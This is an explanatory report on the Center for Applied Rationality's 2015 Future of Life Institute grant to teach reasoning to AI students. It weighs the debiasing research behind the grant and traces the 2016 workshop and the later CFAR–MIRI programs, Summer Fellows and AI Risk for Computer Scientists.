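# CFAR's 2015 grant to train AI researchers in reasoning, and the workshops that followed

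## The 2015 grant and the argument for it

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that teaches reasoning techniques in residential workshops. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-based nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, recommended a grant of $111,757 for CFAR to train promising students of artificial intelligence (AI) in careful reasoning. The grant was part of the first peer-reviewed grant program for AI safety, and it paid for one workshop, in September 2016. CFAR argued that AI researchers need to reason well about the dangers of their own field, that intelligence alone is not enough for this, and that a workshop can help.

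### CFAR's origin

CFAR grew out of the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that did mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about the risks of AI and often dismissed them. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to find a way around this. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, by Issa Rice and Vipul Naik, quotes that account from a *New York Times* article in its first entry.

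The first events followed within months. An eight-day camp in May and June 2011 had "Existential Risk" (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) in its title. The founders incorporated the organization as the Feynman Foundation that July and renamed it CFAR a year later. Rice and Naik count seven main CFAR workshops in 2013 and nine in 2014, so by the time of the grant it was a small organization but experienced at teaching. Salamon led the funded project. Kumar's FLI profile, *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (2016), lists her as CFAR's executive director and cofounder.

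### The grant round

In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Afterwards Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial, and FLI opened a call for proposals to all. Only about $6 million of Musk's money was available for the first round, and FLI had to spend it in equal parts over three years. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, followed the applications as they came in, concluded that FLI would have to turn good ones away, and added $1,186,000.

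On July 1, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that FLI had selected 37 teams from almost 300 proposals. He put the total funding at about $7 million, but FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page lists $6.5 million and a third FLI page lists $7.1 million. CFAR's award was about 1.6% of the round if the total was $7 million.

Most of the money went to research, on topics ranging from learning human preferences by observation to the control of autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists CFAR's award in a separate, much smaller table of "conference and education" grants. CFAR's $111,757 was the second largest of the four grants in that table, which totaled $448,807. The largest, $180,000, went to Wendell Wallach of Yale for a series of expert workshops on autonomous machines. Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000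 for a one-day summit on AI and the future of work.

The fourth, for $88,050, also went to a CFAR program, the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a camp for exceptionally gifted high school students that had run every August since 2012. The applicant was Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford. His argument, similar to Salamon's, was that AI's effect on society depends partly on what sort of people the researchers are, so it is worth reaching them early, with classes on AI, overcoming bias and choosing a career that does a lot of good. The two grants total just under $200,000, but they are separate, and the SPARC money does not affect what CFAR promised to do with the $111,757.

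### What CFAR promised

The Future of Life Institute's *Specialized rationality skills for the AI research community* (2023) reproduces the full public version of the proposal, which consists of two paragraphs of argument and two numbered commitments. CFAR would hold a workshop in 2016 for "45 of the most promising AI students", including undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs, and train them in the thinking skills most relevant to alignment. It would then keep in touch with them to help them stay engaged with the alignment problem, work with each other, discover new skills for themselves, and spread what they had learned through the AI community.

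The award comes to about $2,480 for each of the 45 students. This is an upper bound on the workshop's planned cost per student, because the award had to cover the follow-up too, and CFAR's published text doesn't split the budget between the two. It also doesn't specify the workshop's length, its syllabus, how the 45 would be chosen, or any test of whether they reasoned better at the end. The full application may have included some of this, but FLI published only summaries and abstracts.

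The argument itself has four steps:

1. Very intelligent people are still subject to cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment such as seeking only evidence that confirms what one already believes.
2. These biases are especially likely to distort judgments about AI alignment.
3. Training and practice reduce them.
4. Students who have had the training will pass the skills on.

All four have to hold for the grant to do what CFAR wanted. They are not equally well supported.

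### Intelligence as a protection against bias

For the first step CFAR appealed to "cognitive science research", without naming any. There is plenty, much of it on the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to see less bias in themselves than in others. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) asked 661 Americans to rate how prone they and the average American were to each of 14 biases. About 85% rated themselves as less biased than the average American, by a margin that was statistically significant or nearly so. Only one person rated themselves as clearly more biased. Among the 248 who reported scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, the size of the blind spot was almost unrelated to ability, with correlations of 0.10 for the verbal part and −0.13 for mathematics, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

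West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that abler people have a larger bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others. Because self-reported test scores are a poor measure of ability, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) gave people an ability test in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*. They ran two online experiments with a total of 1,057 Canadians and Americans, and in each they found a correlation of 0.20 between ability and the blind spot. The effect is small, but it is in the direction CFAR would have expected.

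This finding supports only a narrow conclusion, because the blind spot is a single bias, and one about other biases. In their second experiment, Mandel and colleagues also tested 404 people for six ordinary biases. The abler participants did better on three: anchoring (being pulled towards the first number one hears), outcome bias (judging a decision by how it happened to turn out) and belief bias (accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable). Ability made no detectable difference on the other three. A *New Yorker* article reported the 2012 study as showing that smart people are more biased in general. A post on the rationality forum LessWrong, *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, pointed out that West and colleagues had written the opposite, that most biases get weaker as ability goes up. Mandel and colleagues also suspect that the blind spot is partly an artefact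 of the questionnaires, because participants first read that people in general have a bias and then reasonably rate the average respondent as having it.

So the first step holds in a modest form, since intelligence helps against some biases, does little against others, and reliably removes none. But these samples were ordinary adults recruited online, not the "very high-IQ humans" of the proposal. The nearest thing to evidence about researchers is a survey, *Biases in ecological research*, in which scientists rated the risk of bias in their own studies as much lower than in other people's. The difference was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. This mildly supports CFAR's choice to start with students, though a survey taken at one time cannot show that people get worse as they advance.

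### Judgments about AI alignment

CFAR asserted the second step of its argument without evidence. The proposal gives it half a sentence, which names no particular bias and no case where one misled an alignment researcher. The psychological studies do not supply the missing evidence, because their tasks concern attractive strangers, political candidates, crime rates and money already spent.

One possible rationale for the training is that in 2015 nobody had built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. No experiment could correct people's guesses about it, and uncorrected bias can do more damage. This argument is plausible but not an established finding, and it doesn't show whether bias leads people to underestimate the dangers or exaggerate them. A student who loves building AI has a motive to dismiss the dangers, while someone who has spent ten years working on them has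 a motive to exaggerate them. CFAR's founding story reflects the assumption that dismissal is the more common error, since the problem Salamon set out to solve was that people were dismissive.

The workshop plan has the same ambiguity. CFAR planned to teach students to reason well while also exposing them to a particular subject. If students came out more concerned about alignment, the cause could have been better reasoning or several days spent with people who were already concerned. The published plan included no way to distinguish between these explanations.

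### Whether training works

CFAR supported the third step with testimony. According to the proposal, leaders in the new field of alignment had found that deep familiarity with research on bias, together with practice at overcoming it, "has been crucial to progress in the field". The proposal does not name these leaders, and Salamon came from the same small field. A more serious problem is that the blind spot research gives reason to distrust people's reports that they have overcome their own biases.

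Experiments are a better guide, but few relevant ones existed in 2015. For a workshop to change how someone does research, its effect has to last and to transfer to tasks unlike those in the training, without reminders. In August 2015, a month after the award, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, tested 154 people four weeks after training on ten biases, but still described the aim as "to initiate the exploration" of methods for lasting improvement in real life. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies that had checked for an effect at least two weeks later or had looked for transfer to realistic conditions. They screened 52 and kept 12. All 12 had measured whether the effect lasted, and most found that it did, typically after training with computer games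 that let players practice against a few specific biases. The only study that had measured transfer found some, but Korteling and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to expect training to help people much in real decisions.

They also noted that merely teaching people about biases does not remove those biases. This counts against the "deep familiarity" half of CFAR's formula, so CFAR's case depends mainly on the other half, practice.

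Classroom training to reduce cognitive biases has a small effect on average. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. Compared with controls, trained students improved by 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the average trained student ahead of roughly 60% of untrained ones. The reviewers judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of flawed results, and whether the learning carries beyond the classroom remained an open question.

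Two studies are more encouraging. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) followed 397 undergraduates, 113 of whom took a semester-long class built around five rules of reasoning. One rule was to ignore costs that can't be recovered. The teacher first got students to commit to each rule on an easy example, then spent the rest of the term mixing in harder cases where they were likely to forget it. At the start, both groups rated money already spent as a fairly strong reason to carry on with a plan, at about 5.4 on a seven-point scale. By the end, the trained students' rating had fallen to 1.4 and the others' had not changed. Four of the five biases shrank by large amounts.

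Sixteen months later, Bishop and colleagues reached 94 of the students, only 28 of whom had taken the class. The trained group had kept nearly all of its gains on sunk costs and neglected alternatives, but had lost about half of its gains on inferring causes from correlations. The comparison has weaknesses. Students had chosen their own classes, and each bias was tested with a single question. The later test also used the same format as the earlier ones and came from the same researchers, one of whom had taught the class. This is still the best evidence for lasting effects, but they took a semester of repeated practice, much more than a workshop provides.

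The best evidence on transfer comes from Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They gave 290 graduate students in three professional programs a single training session against confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without being told it was related to the training. Scheduling accidents determined which students did the case before the session and which did it after. Those who had already had the training were 19% less likely to choose the inferior option. This is close to what CFAR needed to be true, since one short session helped bright graduate students with a problem they had no reason to connect to it. However, the study covered only one bias and one decision, while a research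 career in alignment involves years of decisions.

Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with the largest blind spots benefit least from training against a different bias. This matters for deciding whom to invite, because the students who most needed CFAR's workshop would, on this evidence, have been the hardest to help.

The evidence for the third step therefore looks stronger today than what CFAR offered in 2015. Practice can weaken particular biases, sometimes for a long time. FLI's reviewers could not have known most of this. None of the experiments used CFAR's curriculum or measured how well anyone reasoned about AI.

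### Passing the skills on

The argument depended most on the fourth step, because CFAR's stated aim was to spread skills and norms "throughout the AI community", and 45 people are a tiny part of that community. Without onward teaching, the grant would buy one workshop for a few dozen students at up to $2,480 each. CFAR gave no evidence that people who learn to reason better go on to teach their colleagues. The debiasing experiments don't provide any either, since they measured only what trained people did themselves.

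For this step, CFAR planned to stay in contact with the students and help them collaborate. The published plan includes no staff, schedule or budget for this.

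## The workshop of September 2016

The FLI grant paid for "CFAR for ML" (machine learning), a workshop that CFAR held in September 2016. More than three years later, in an online reply to an attendee, one of the organizers described it as a one-off experiment that consisted of most of a standard CFAR workshop plus an extra day of discussion about AI alignment. CFAR ran the workshop without MIRI.

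### Identifying the event

In *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Rice and Naik ask whether the money went to the MIRI Summer Fellows program, which CFAR and MIRI ran together, and note that FLI's grant pages don't include this information. The organizer's reply settles the question. The dates already made that use of the money unlikely, because the 2015 program ended on July 26, FLI paid the grant on September 1, and CFAR had promised a workshop for 2016.

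Little else about the event is on record. Rice and Naik have no entry for it and no count of CFAR's workshops in 2016, because CFAR doesn't seem to have published an annual review for that year. FLI's annual report for 2016, *Making a Difference*, gives a total of 15 workshops funded by its grants but doesn't list them. It describes Wallach's and Vardi's projects, which were in the same small group of grants, but doesn't mention CFAR. So almost everything known about CFAR for ML comes from one short comment. Its author helped run the event and was correcting a factual mistake, so the basic facts are probably right.

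### Plan and outcome

CFAR held the workshop in 2016, as promised, but with about half of the 45 participants it had proposed. The organizer compared the roughly 15 participants of CFAR's later workshops for computer scientists with "23", which implies that 23 people came to CFAR for ML. The reason for the shortfall is unknown. CFAR may have had too few good applicants, or it may have preferred a smaller group. A workshop of 45 would have been large for CFAR, which put its usual size at around 32.

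The grant comes to $4,859 for each of the 23 people, nearly twice the $2,480 implied by the plan. Both figures are upper bounds, and CFAR's final spending is unknown.

The content also differed from the proposal, which matters more for the argument behind the grant. CFAR had promised to teach the thinking skills most relevant to alignment, but it mostly taught its general course. *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys's survey of CFAR's alumni, reports that standard workshops lasted four days in 2014 and 2015, so CFAR for ML probably lasted four or five days, with one of them spent on alignment. The instructors may have adapted the general classes to AI researchers, but there is no evidence that they did.

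There is no known account of the promised follow-up either. CFAR had the means to provide it. During 2015 it had set up email exercises and online hangouts for people who had finished its ordinary workshops, and had begun to use alumni as volunteer mentors. It is unknown whether the 23 participants received any of this, worked together afterwards or taught anyone else. This is a serious gap because the plan relied on participants passing the skills on.

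One attendee has publicly given a lukewarm impression of the workshop. A computer scientist had found the talks on AI risk at a later workshop too abstract to engage with. In response, the attendee reported leaving the CFAR for ML workshop with "a similar amount of confusion" and told the computer scientist not to feel at fault. The attendee also thought the 2016 event was a prototype of the later series, which prompted the organizer's correction. This is the impression of one person out of 23, written years later, so it is weak evidence of how the workshop went for the rest.

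### What a standard workshop taught

CFAR's classes taught short mental procedures, which participants practiced on problems from their own lives. One of the simplest was to spend five minutes, timed by a clock, trying to solve an important problem. Five longer techniques give a fair idea of the course, though the organizers of CFAR for ML left out some of the standard material, and it is unclear which parts.

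The *inner simulator* is CFAR's name for a person's gut sense of what will happen next. It works best on concrete questions. A student who plans to submit a paper by May imagines that May has come and the paper isn't finished, then notices how surprising this feels. If it isn't surprising, the student asks what probably went wrong (perhaps the experiments took a month longer than planned) and changes the plan to allow for it. The student repeats this until failure would be surprising. The method relies on experience. Students have never seen a superintelligence, so their gut sense of how one would behave deserves much less trust than their gut sense about deadlines, which they have often seen missed.

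A *trigger-action plan* links a specific cue to a small action. The student picks a useful habit, such as predicting results before seeing them, and a cue that will be hard to miss. One such plan is "when I open a results file, I write down the number I expect". The student then imagines the sequence several times, so that the cue brings the action to mind without effort. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions. Keys cites earlier research in which the plans were less helpful to people who felt pressure to meet others' extremely high expectations, which could be a drawback for ambitious doctoral students.

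*Goal factoring* starts from something a person already does. Suppose a student spends every Thursday afternoon at a reading group. The student lists each purpose the group serves, such as keeping up with new papers, seeing friends and pleasing a supervisor, and looks for a better way to achieve each one. The student then imagines dropping the group with all the replacements in place. Any remaining reluctance suggests that the list is missing a purpose, so the student adds it and tries again. Sometimes the student concludes that the reading group was worth the time.

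*Focusing*, which CFAR took from the psychologist Eugene Gendlin, is a way of finding out what a vague unease is about. The person sits quietly, brings one issue to mind and waits for a physical feeling that goes with it, such as tightness in the chest. They then try a word or phrase for the feeling and adjust it until it fits. "Worried about my thesis" might become "embarrassed that I no longer believe in it", which needs a different response. CFAR taught that emotions carry information and can motivate people, so it was better to examine them than to suppress them.

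The fifth technique, *double crux*, is for two people who disagree. A person's crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change their opinion. The two look for a crux they share and investigate that instead of the original question.

### A double crux on whether to work on alignment

In a hypothetical case from 2016, Ines, a doctoral student in machine learning, wants to spend five years on mainstream research before she considers alignment. Karl, another doctoral student in the field, thinks she should switch now. They begin by settling on a statement that both understand in the same way: Ines should move her thesis to alignment within a year.

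Each of them then writes down their reasons and asks of each one, "If I learned that this was false, would I change my mind?" Ines's first reason is that hardly any professors supervise alignment research. But she would stay where she is even if she found a good supervisor, so this isn't a crux. Her second reason is that today's alignment research will be useless once AI methods change. She would switch if she were wrong about that, so this is a crux.

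Karl's first reason is that very capable AI could arrive within 20 years. He thinks he would give the same advice even if it were 50 years away, because the field has so few people. He also believes that early research will carry over to later systems. If he didn't, he would tell Ines to build up her general skills first.

Their double crux is now whether alignment research stays useful after the dominant methods change. They disagree about this, and each would change their mind about Ines's thesis if they changed their mind about it.

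The next step is to turn it into something they can check. Neural networks took over much of machine learning from about 2012, so Ines and Karl agree to pick ten older ideas about getting machines to do what people want and find out how many researchers still build on. If the count is four or more, Ines will switch. If it is one or none, Karl will withdraw his advice. If it is two or three, they will look for another crux. One idea that would count is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what a person wants by watching them act. It dates from around 2000, and FLI's list of 2016 papers by its grantees includes a new version from Stuart Russell's team, in which the person and the machine cooperate.

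The procedure has turned a vague argument about careers into a question that a few days of reading could help answer. The answer could still be wrong, because ten ideas are a small sample and the next change of method may not resemble the last one. A more basic limitation is that double crux only brings out beliefs on which people differ. Ines and Karl both assume that alignment is a real problem, so neither lists it as a crux and they never examine it. The same could happen at a workshop where most people already share a view about AI risk.

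### The 2015 longitudinal study

CFAR had studied how its standard workshop affected earlier participants. Keys, a research associate at CFAR, surveyed people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015, once about a week before the workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 (69%) took the second. Their average age was 27.

Keys reports 24 outcomes covering well-being, personality, behavior and productivity. Thirteen improved by a statistically significant amount; chance alone would have produced one or two significant results. The table gives a selection, with changes measured in standard deviations.

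| Outcome | Change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Solving a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
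| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

These changes are small to moderate. The largest would move someone from the middle of the original group to about its 67th percentile. Participants also reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before.

The results on cognitive bias matter most for the 2015 grant, and they are inconclusive. Keys tested four kinds of error, giving each question to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody saw the same question twice. On three of the four, including anchoring, participants showed no detectable bias even before the workshop, so these tests couldn't show a reduction. The fourth test was the logic puzzle in the table. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is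 a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but most people think they can't tell. Before the workshop 34% answered correctly, and afterwards 43% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keys concluded that the study was too small to measure biases in this group, so its results aren't evidence that the workshop failed to reduce them.

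The positive results have two main weaknesses. Nearly all of them are self-reports to the organization that taught the participants, and there was no control group. A workshop can teach people which answer sounds good, so Keys advises putting less weight on two of the changes: planning for obstacles, which is part of the "effective approaches" score, and finding emotions helpful. These changes appear in the top two rows of the table.

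The study had no control group, but Keys offers indirect checks, some of them persuasive. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year at this age, far less than the 0.24 in the study. If participants had simply been maturing, those who took the second survey later should have improved more, but they didn't. Dropouts don't seem to explain the gains either. CFAR followed up with non-respondents from the last two workshops until 88% of participants had answered, and the average improvement for those workshops was the same as in the whole sample.

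It is harder to rule out that people sign up when their lives are going badly and would have recovered anyway. Keys's main evidence against this is a poll of five CFAR staff members, who on average thought that participants were doing slightly better than usual when they arrived. A small randomized trial that CFAR ran in 2012 gives some support, since it also found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they can solve their problems. The study makes it likely that people felt somewhat more effective a year after a workshop, but it doesn't show how much of the change the workshop caused or whether friends or colleagues would have noticed. CFAR was also surveying two friends of each participant, but was still collecting answers when Keys wrote.

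None of the 24 outcomes concerned AI. Keys writes that people's "epistemics", meaning how well they form their beliefs, were not a focus of the study. CFAR had tried to measure this in 2012 by interviewing participants about intellectual topics before their workshop and scoring how well they reasoned. The scores were unreliable and the interviews took a lot of work, so CFAR never did the second round of interviews that would have shown any change. No known study has measured how CFAR's training affects reasoning about AI, at the 2016 workshop or any other. CFAR would probably have learned little from a follow-up survey of the 23 participants alone. It kept collecting data like that of the 2015 study but, according to a staff member who signed as Dan, mostly analyzed several workshops together, because one workshop has too few people to separate a real effect from noise.

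## The programs run with MIRI, 2015 to 2020

CFAR also ran two longer-lived programs with MIRI for AI safety recruits, which together had many times more participants than CFAR for ML. They taught many of the same techniques but spent much more of their time on alignment.

### MIRI Summer Fellows

The first MIRI Summer Fellows program ran from July 7 to July 26, 2015, before FLI paid out CFAR's grant, so the program's results can't be credited to the grant. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists the program among the events MIRI sponsored.

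FLI's conference in Puerto Rico helped prompt the program. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), MIRI expected the conference to create momentum and prepared to grow, partly by working with CFAR on a program to help computer scientists and mathematicians contribute to alignment research. The organizers called the program a last-minute idea. They announced it ten weeks before it was due to start and planned to run it only if they found at least 14 good participants. They thought it would have been impossible a year earlier, before AI risk became a respectable topic.

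MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes the second edition, which ran for 16 days in June 2016 and had 14 attendees, ranging from undergraduates and startup founders to assistant professors. The program began with a four-day CFAR retreat. After a rest day, the fellows took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda and then worked together on research topics for three days. After another day off, they spent the last three days practicing forecasting, meeting MIRI researchers one on one, discussing "security mindset" (the habit of looking for ways a system could fail or be attacked) and planning future research.

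MIRI's agenda was highly mathematical. One problem on it was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one hasn't been able to settle. Suppose a computation will output a single number, perhaps 3 or 7. Someone who can't work out which should still give those two outcomes probabilities that add up to no more than 1. They should also learn from patterns. After seeing enough digits of π, for example, they should expect 3 and 8 to turn up equally often, even without a proof. In 2015 MIRI's researchers found a separate method for each requirement, and the next task was to find one that met both.

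The CFAR retreat took up four of the 12 working days in MIRI's outline. At CFAR for ML, three months later, the proportions were roughly reversed.

MIRI also used the program to find staff. It traced three hires to the 2015 edition, one full-time researcher and two part-time, without naming them. The full-time hire was probably Scott Garrabrant, who joined in December 2015 and later led MIRI's mathematical work on the foundations of reasoning and decision-making. That would have been a large gain for MIRI, which had only six full-time researchers at the end of the year. But the program was not the only reason for the hire. In its review, MIRI said its job offers to Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász resulted from that summer's events as a whole, which included six research workshops. Garrabrant had taken part in at least one of those workshops. MIRI's *September 2015 newsletter* (2015) also credits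 a successful fundraiser, without which MIRI might have had no money to hire them.

Later editions were larger and harder to get into. MIRI (2018) reported that 50 people applied for 20 places in 2017, and more than 170 applied for 30 in 2018. The 2018 edition, renamed the AI Summer Fellows Program, lasted 18 days, according to *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*. MIRI found it more mathematical than the year before and better at starting collaborations. The attendees spent July 10 writing up their ideas for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (2018) collects the 28 resulting posts. Unlike CFAR for ML, the 2018 program therefore produced work that outsiders can judge for themselves.

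The fifth edition, in August 2019, had 31 participants, according to CFAR's *August newsletter* (2019). If the first edition had 14 participants, its stated minimum, the five editions offered about 110 places in all. At the end of 2019, MIRI was considering a shorter version for the next summer.

### The change of mission in December 2016

CFAR for ML and the first two Summer Fellows programs took place while CFAR still presented itself as neutral between causes. In December 2016 CFAR announced a new focus on AI safety and existential risk. Salamon, who wrote the announcement, argued that efforts to reduce these risks were held back less by a shortage of supporters than by "our collective epistemology", meaning how well people form beliefs together. Someone who picks up the view that AI is dangerous without the reasoning behind it adds to the number of supporters but is poorly placed to notice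 when the view is wrong or a plan built on it makes no sense. CFAR would therefore try to improve how people in the small groups working on existential risk think, both individually and together.

It named three groups to serve. The first was graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI who cared about the problem and wanted to think better. The second was people choosing careers who were part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The third was "rationality geeks", who wanted to understand how thinking works and how to make it work on subjects as confusing as AI safety.

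The new plan relied less than the 2015 proposal on participants passing the skills on to others. Salamon's argument implied that a few small groups do most of the important work. If so, CFAR could train many of their members directly.

Salamon summed up the approach as "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". A Brier score measures the accuracy of probability estimates. For one event, it is the square of the gap between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, an estimate of 40% scores 0.36 and an estimate of 90% scores 0.01. A commenter pointed out that lower scores are better, so boosting them is a mistake. More seriously, the commenter noted that the score barely separates someone who gave a 1% chance to an event that happened (0.98) from someone who gave it one in a million (almost exactly 1). This is a drawback for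 a group concerned with catastrophes that many people consider very unlikely.

The change upset some of CFAR's supporters. A lawyer who worked on homelessness, and who had attended one of the first camps in 2011, made the most detailed case against it. The lawyer argued that if nearly everyone CFAR taught and socialized with already believed that AI risk was the most important cause, its staff would be tempted to develop only methods of reasoning that supported this belief. They would also miss techniques that other sorts of people might have invented. And they would find it hard to tell whether their methods worked, because AI risk has no simple measure of progress like the temperature, which both people who work on global warming and those who doubt them can check.

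Others had related worries. One commenter agreed that AI safety was important but feared that participants would feel pressure to accept that without thinking it through. The commenter would have preferred a separate organization for the AI work. A recent participant who doubted much of MIRI's work had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was, or at least appeared to be, separate from MIRI.

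CFAR replied that the public workshops would continue, at least for now, with about as much development work as before. It valued a community of people with varied interests who would add to the art of reasoning, and it still needed the workshop fees. It also offered to help others run their own programs. One commenter defended the change, arguing that people who know everyone in a group is committed to AI safety can rely on each other when they make plans, and that an organization that appears neutral can't give them this assurance.

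CFAR kept much of its breadth in practice. CFAR (2019) estimated that about half of its workshop output in 2018 and 2019 went to recruiting and training people for technical safety research. The lawyer had objected to CFAR giving all of its effort to AI researchers, but had said that half would be fine. The concern about neutrality is harder to dismiss, because CFAR reported that material developed for its AI workshops was making its way into its other programs. The focus on AI therefore influenced what CFAR taught more generally, which may have done no harm but was how the lawyer had expected harm to occur.

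### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

Most of this AI work took place in a new series, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten research staff within two years. MIRI and CFAR held the first AIRCS workshop in February 2018. MIRI initially described the series as invite-only and aimed at potential hires with strong engineering backgrounds, though the workshops later took open applications.

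The workshops lasted four to five days. Most took place at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, a former bed-and-breakfast about two hours by car from Berkeley. Participants paid nothing, and MIRI promised in *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* to cover travel from anywhere in the world. Many participants came from functional programming, which builds software out of mathematical functions. MIRI did much of its work in Haskell, a functional language, and thought functional programmers had a style of thinking suited to alignment.

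About half of the curriculum was reasoning techniques. The rest covered AI forecasting, differing views of where the technical problems lie, and possible paths for research. One organizer said that later workshops gave more time to AI risk, or to the biases that seem to come up when people discuss it. This is closer to what CFAR had promised FLI in 2015 than the workshop FLI funded was. In the summer of 2019, CFAR and MIRI also ran a follow-up workshop for AIRCS alumni who wanted to go deeper.

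The programs differed in several ways:

| | CFAR for ML | MIRI Summer Fellows | AIRCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 2016 | Summers of 2015 to 2019 | February 2018 to early 2020 |
| Organizers | CFAR | CFAR and MIRI | CFAR and MIRI |
| Length | Probably 4 or 5 days | 2 to 3 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
| Participants per event | 23 | 14 to 31 | About 15 |
| Emphasis | General reasoning | Mathematics and research practice | Computer science and AI risk |

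*MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) adds that Summer Fellows was more for people interested in "embedded agency", MIRI's term for the problems an agent faces when it is part of the world it reasons about. AIRCS asked for less commitment and was open to people who had never thought about AI safety.

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) counts eight AIRCS workshops in 2018, and MIRI (2019) counts eight more the next year. At 15 participants each, the workshops had an estimated 240 places, or 270 using the organizer's figure of about nine workshops a year. The number of different people was probably a little lower because some alumni came back. Even the lower estimate is ten times the attendance of CFAR for ML.

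The series was a large commitment for both organizations. CFAR spent about a third of its staff time on it. MIRI said recruiting, including AIRCS, was the largest use of the unexpected donations it spent in 2018. Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended $2,652,500 for MIRI over two years, and MIRI's planned activities included the computer science workshops and the summer program.

By December 2019 MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates. CFAR counted 12 graduates who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, at MIRI or elsewhere, and thought the workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" for nine of them. Three of the 12 had since left those positions. So about one workshop place in 20 had led to work in the field. CFAR expected more to follow because earlier programs had sometimes taken a couple of years to show results.

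It is much harder to say how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. MIRI picked many participants because they already looked like possible hires, and some of them would probably have joined without a workshop. CFAR had reported a less flattering figure in August 2019, when only about half of the eight alumni in new full-time safety jobs said AIRCS had played a substantial part. The two figures are based on different standards, and CFAR acknowledged that neither it nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened otherwise.

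MIRI planned ten workshops for 2020 but held the last one early that year, before the COVID-19 pandemic. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records that CFAR announced a sabbatical in June 2020. As of 2023, MIRI had no plans for more AIRCS workshops.

### A job candidate's account

Arthur Milchior, a French computer scientist who had worked on logic and automata theory, wrote a long account of attending AIRCS while MIRI was considering him for an internship. He had applied after reading a post in which Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher, urged software engineers in effective altruism to apply. Shlegeris also handled admissions to AIRCS, taught there and did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineering jobs, so he could both teach and recruit the same participant.

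After an online quiz and two calls, MIRI invited Milchior to the workshop and paid him for a two-day programming task. At AIRCS, the instructors asked participants to practice CFAR's techniques on an AI problem or a personal one. Milchior chose personal problems, but his main one was that he needed a job, and the person helping him with it might have a say in whether he got one. He had the same difficulty with "circling", a group exercise in which people try to notice and describe what they are feeling. The organizers also asked for his feedback on the workshop before MIRI told him its decision.

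Milchior felt that his position also affected what he said about AI. In one talk, Shlegeris compared the computing done by brains, and by the whole of evolution, with the power of present and future computers. By these numbers, a supercomputer should already be able to simulate a human, yet nobody had done anything close. Shlegeris asked the participants what was wrong with the argument. Milchior replied that one would have to simulate the environment as well as the brains. He didn't mention his main objection, that software does nothing impressive until somebody with a precise plan makes it work, because it was hard to put into words and he thought it wouldn't help his chances of being hired.

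This is more serious than awkwardness, because AIRCS was supposed to help people reason about AI risk, and Milchior withheld his best counterargument partly because he wanted a job from the people making the argument. He did tell the staff repeatedly that he doubted the risk was as high as they believed. One of them answered that his questions showed he didn't understand it.

He had a better experience after the class on double crux. In a discussion with staff about whether human-level AI would ever arrive, he realized he was far more pessimistic than they were about the future of research. He expected companies to avoid decades of work with no return, and universities to lack the money for it. He wasn't sure the class had helped, but double crux is meant to uncover this kind of underlying disagreement.

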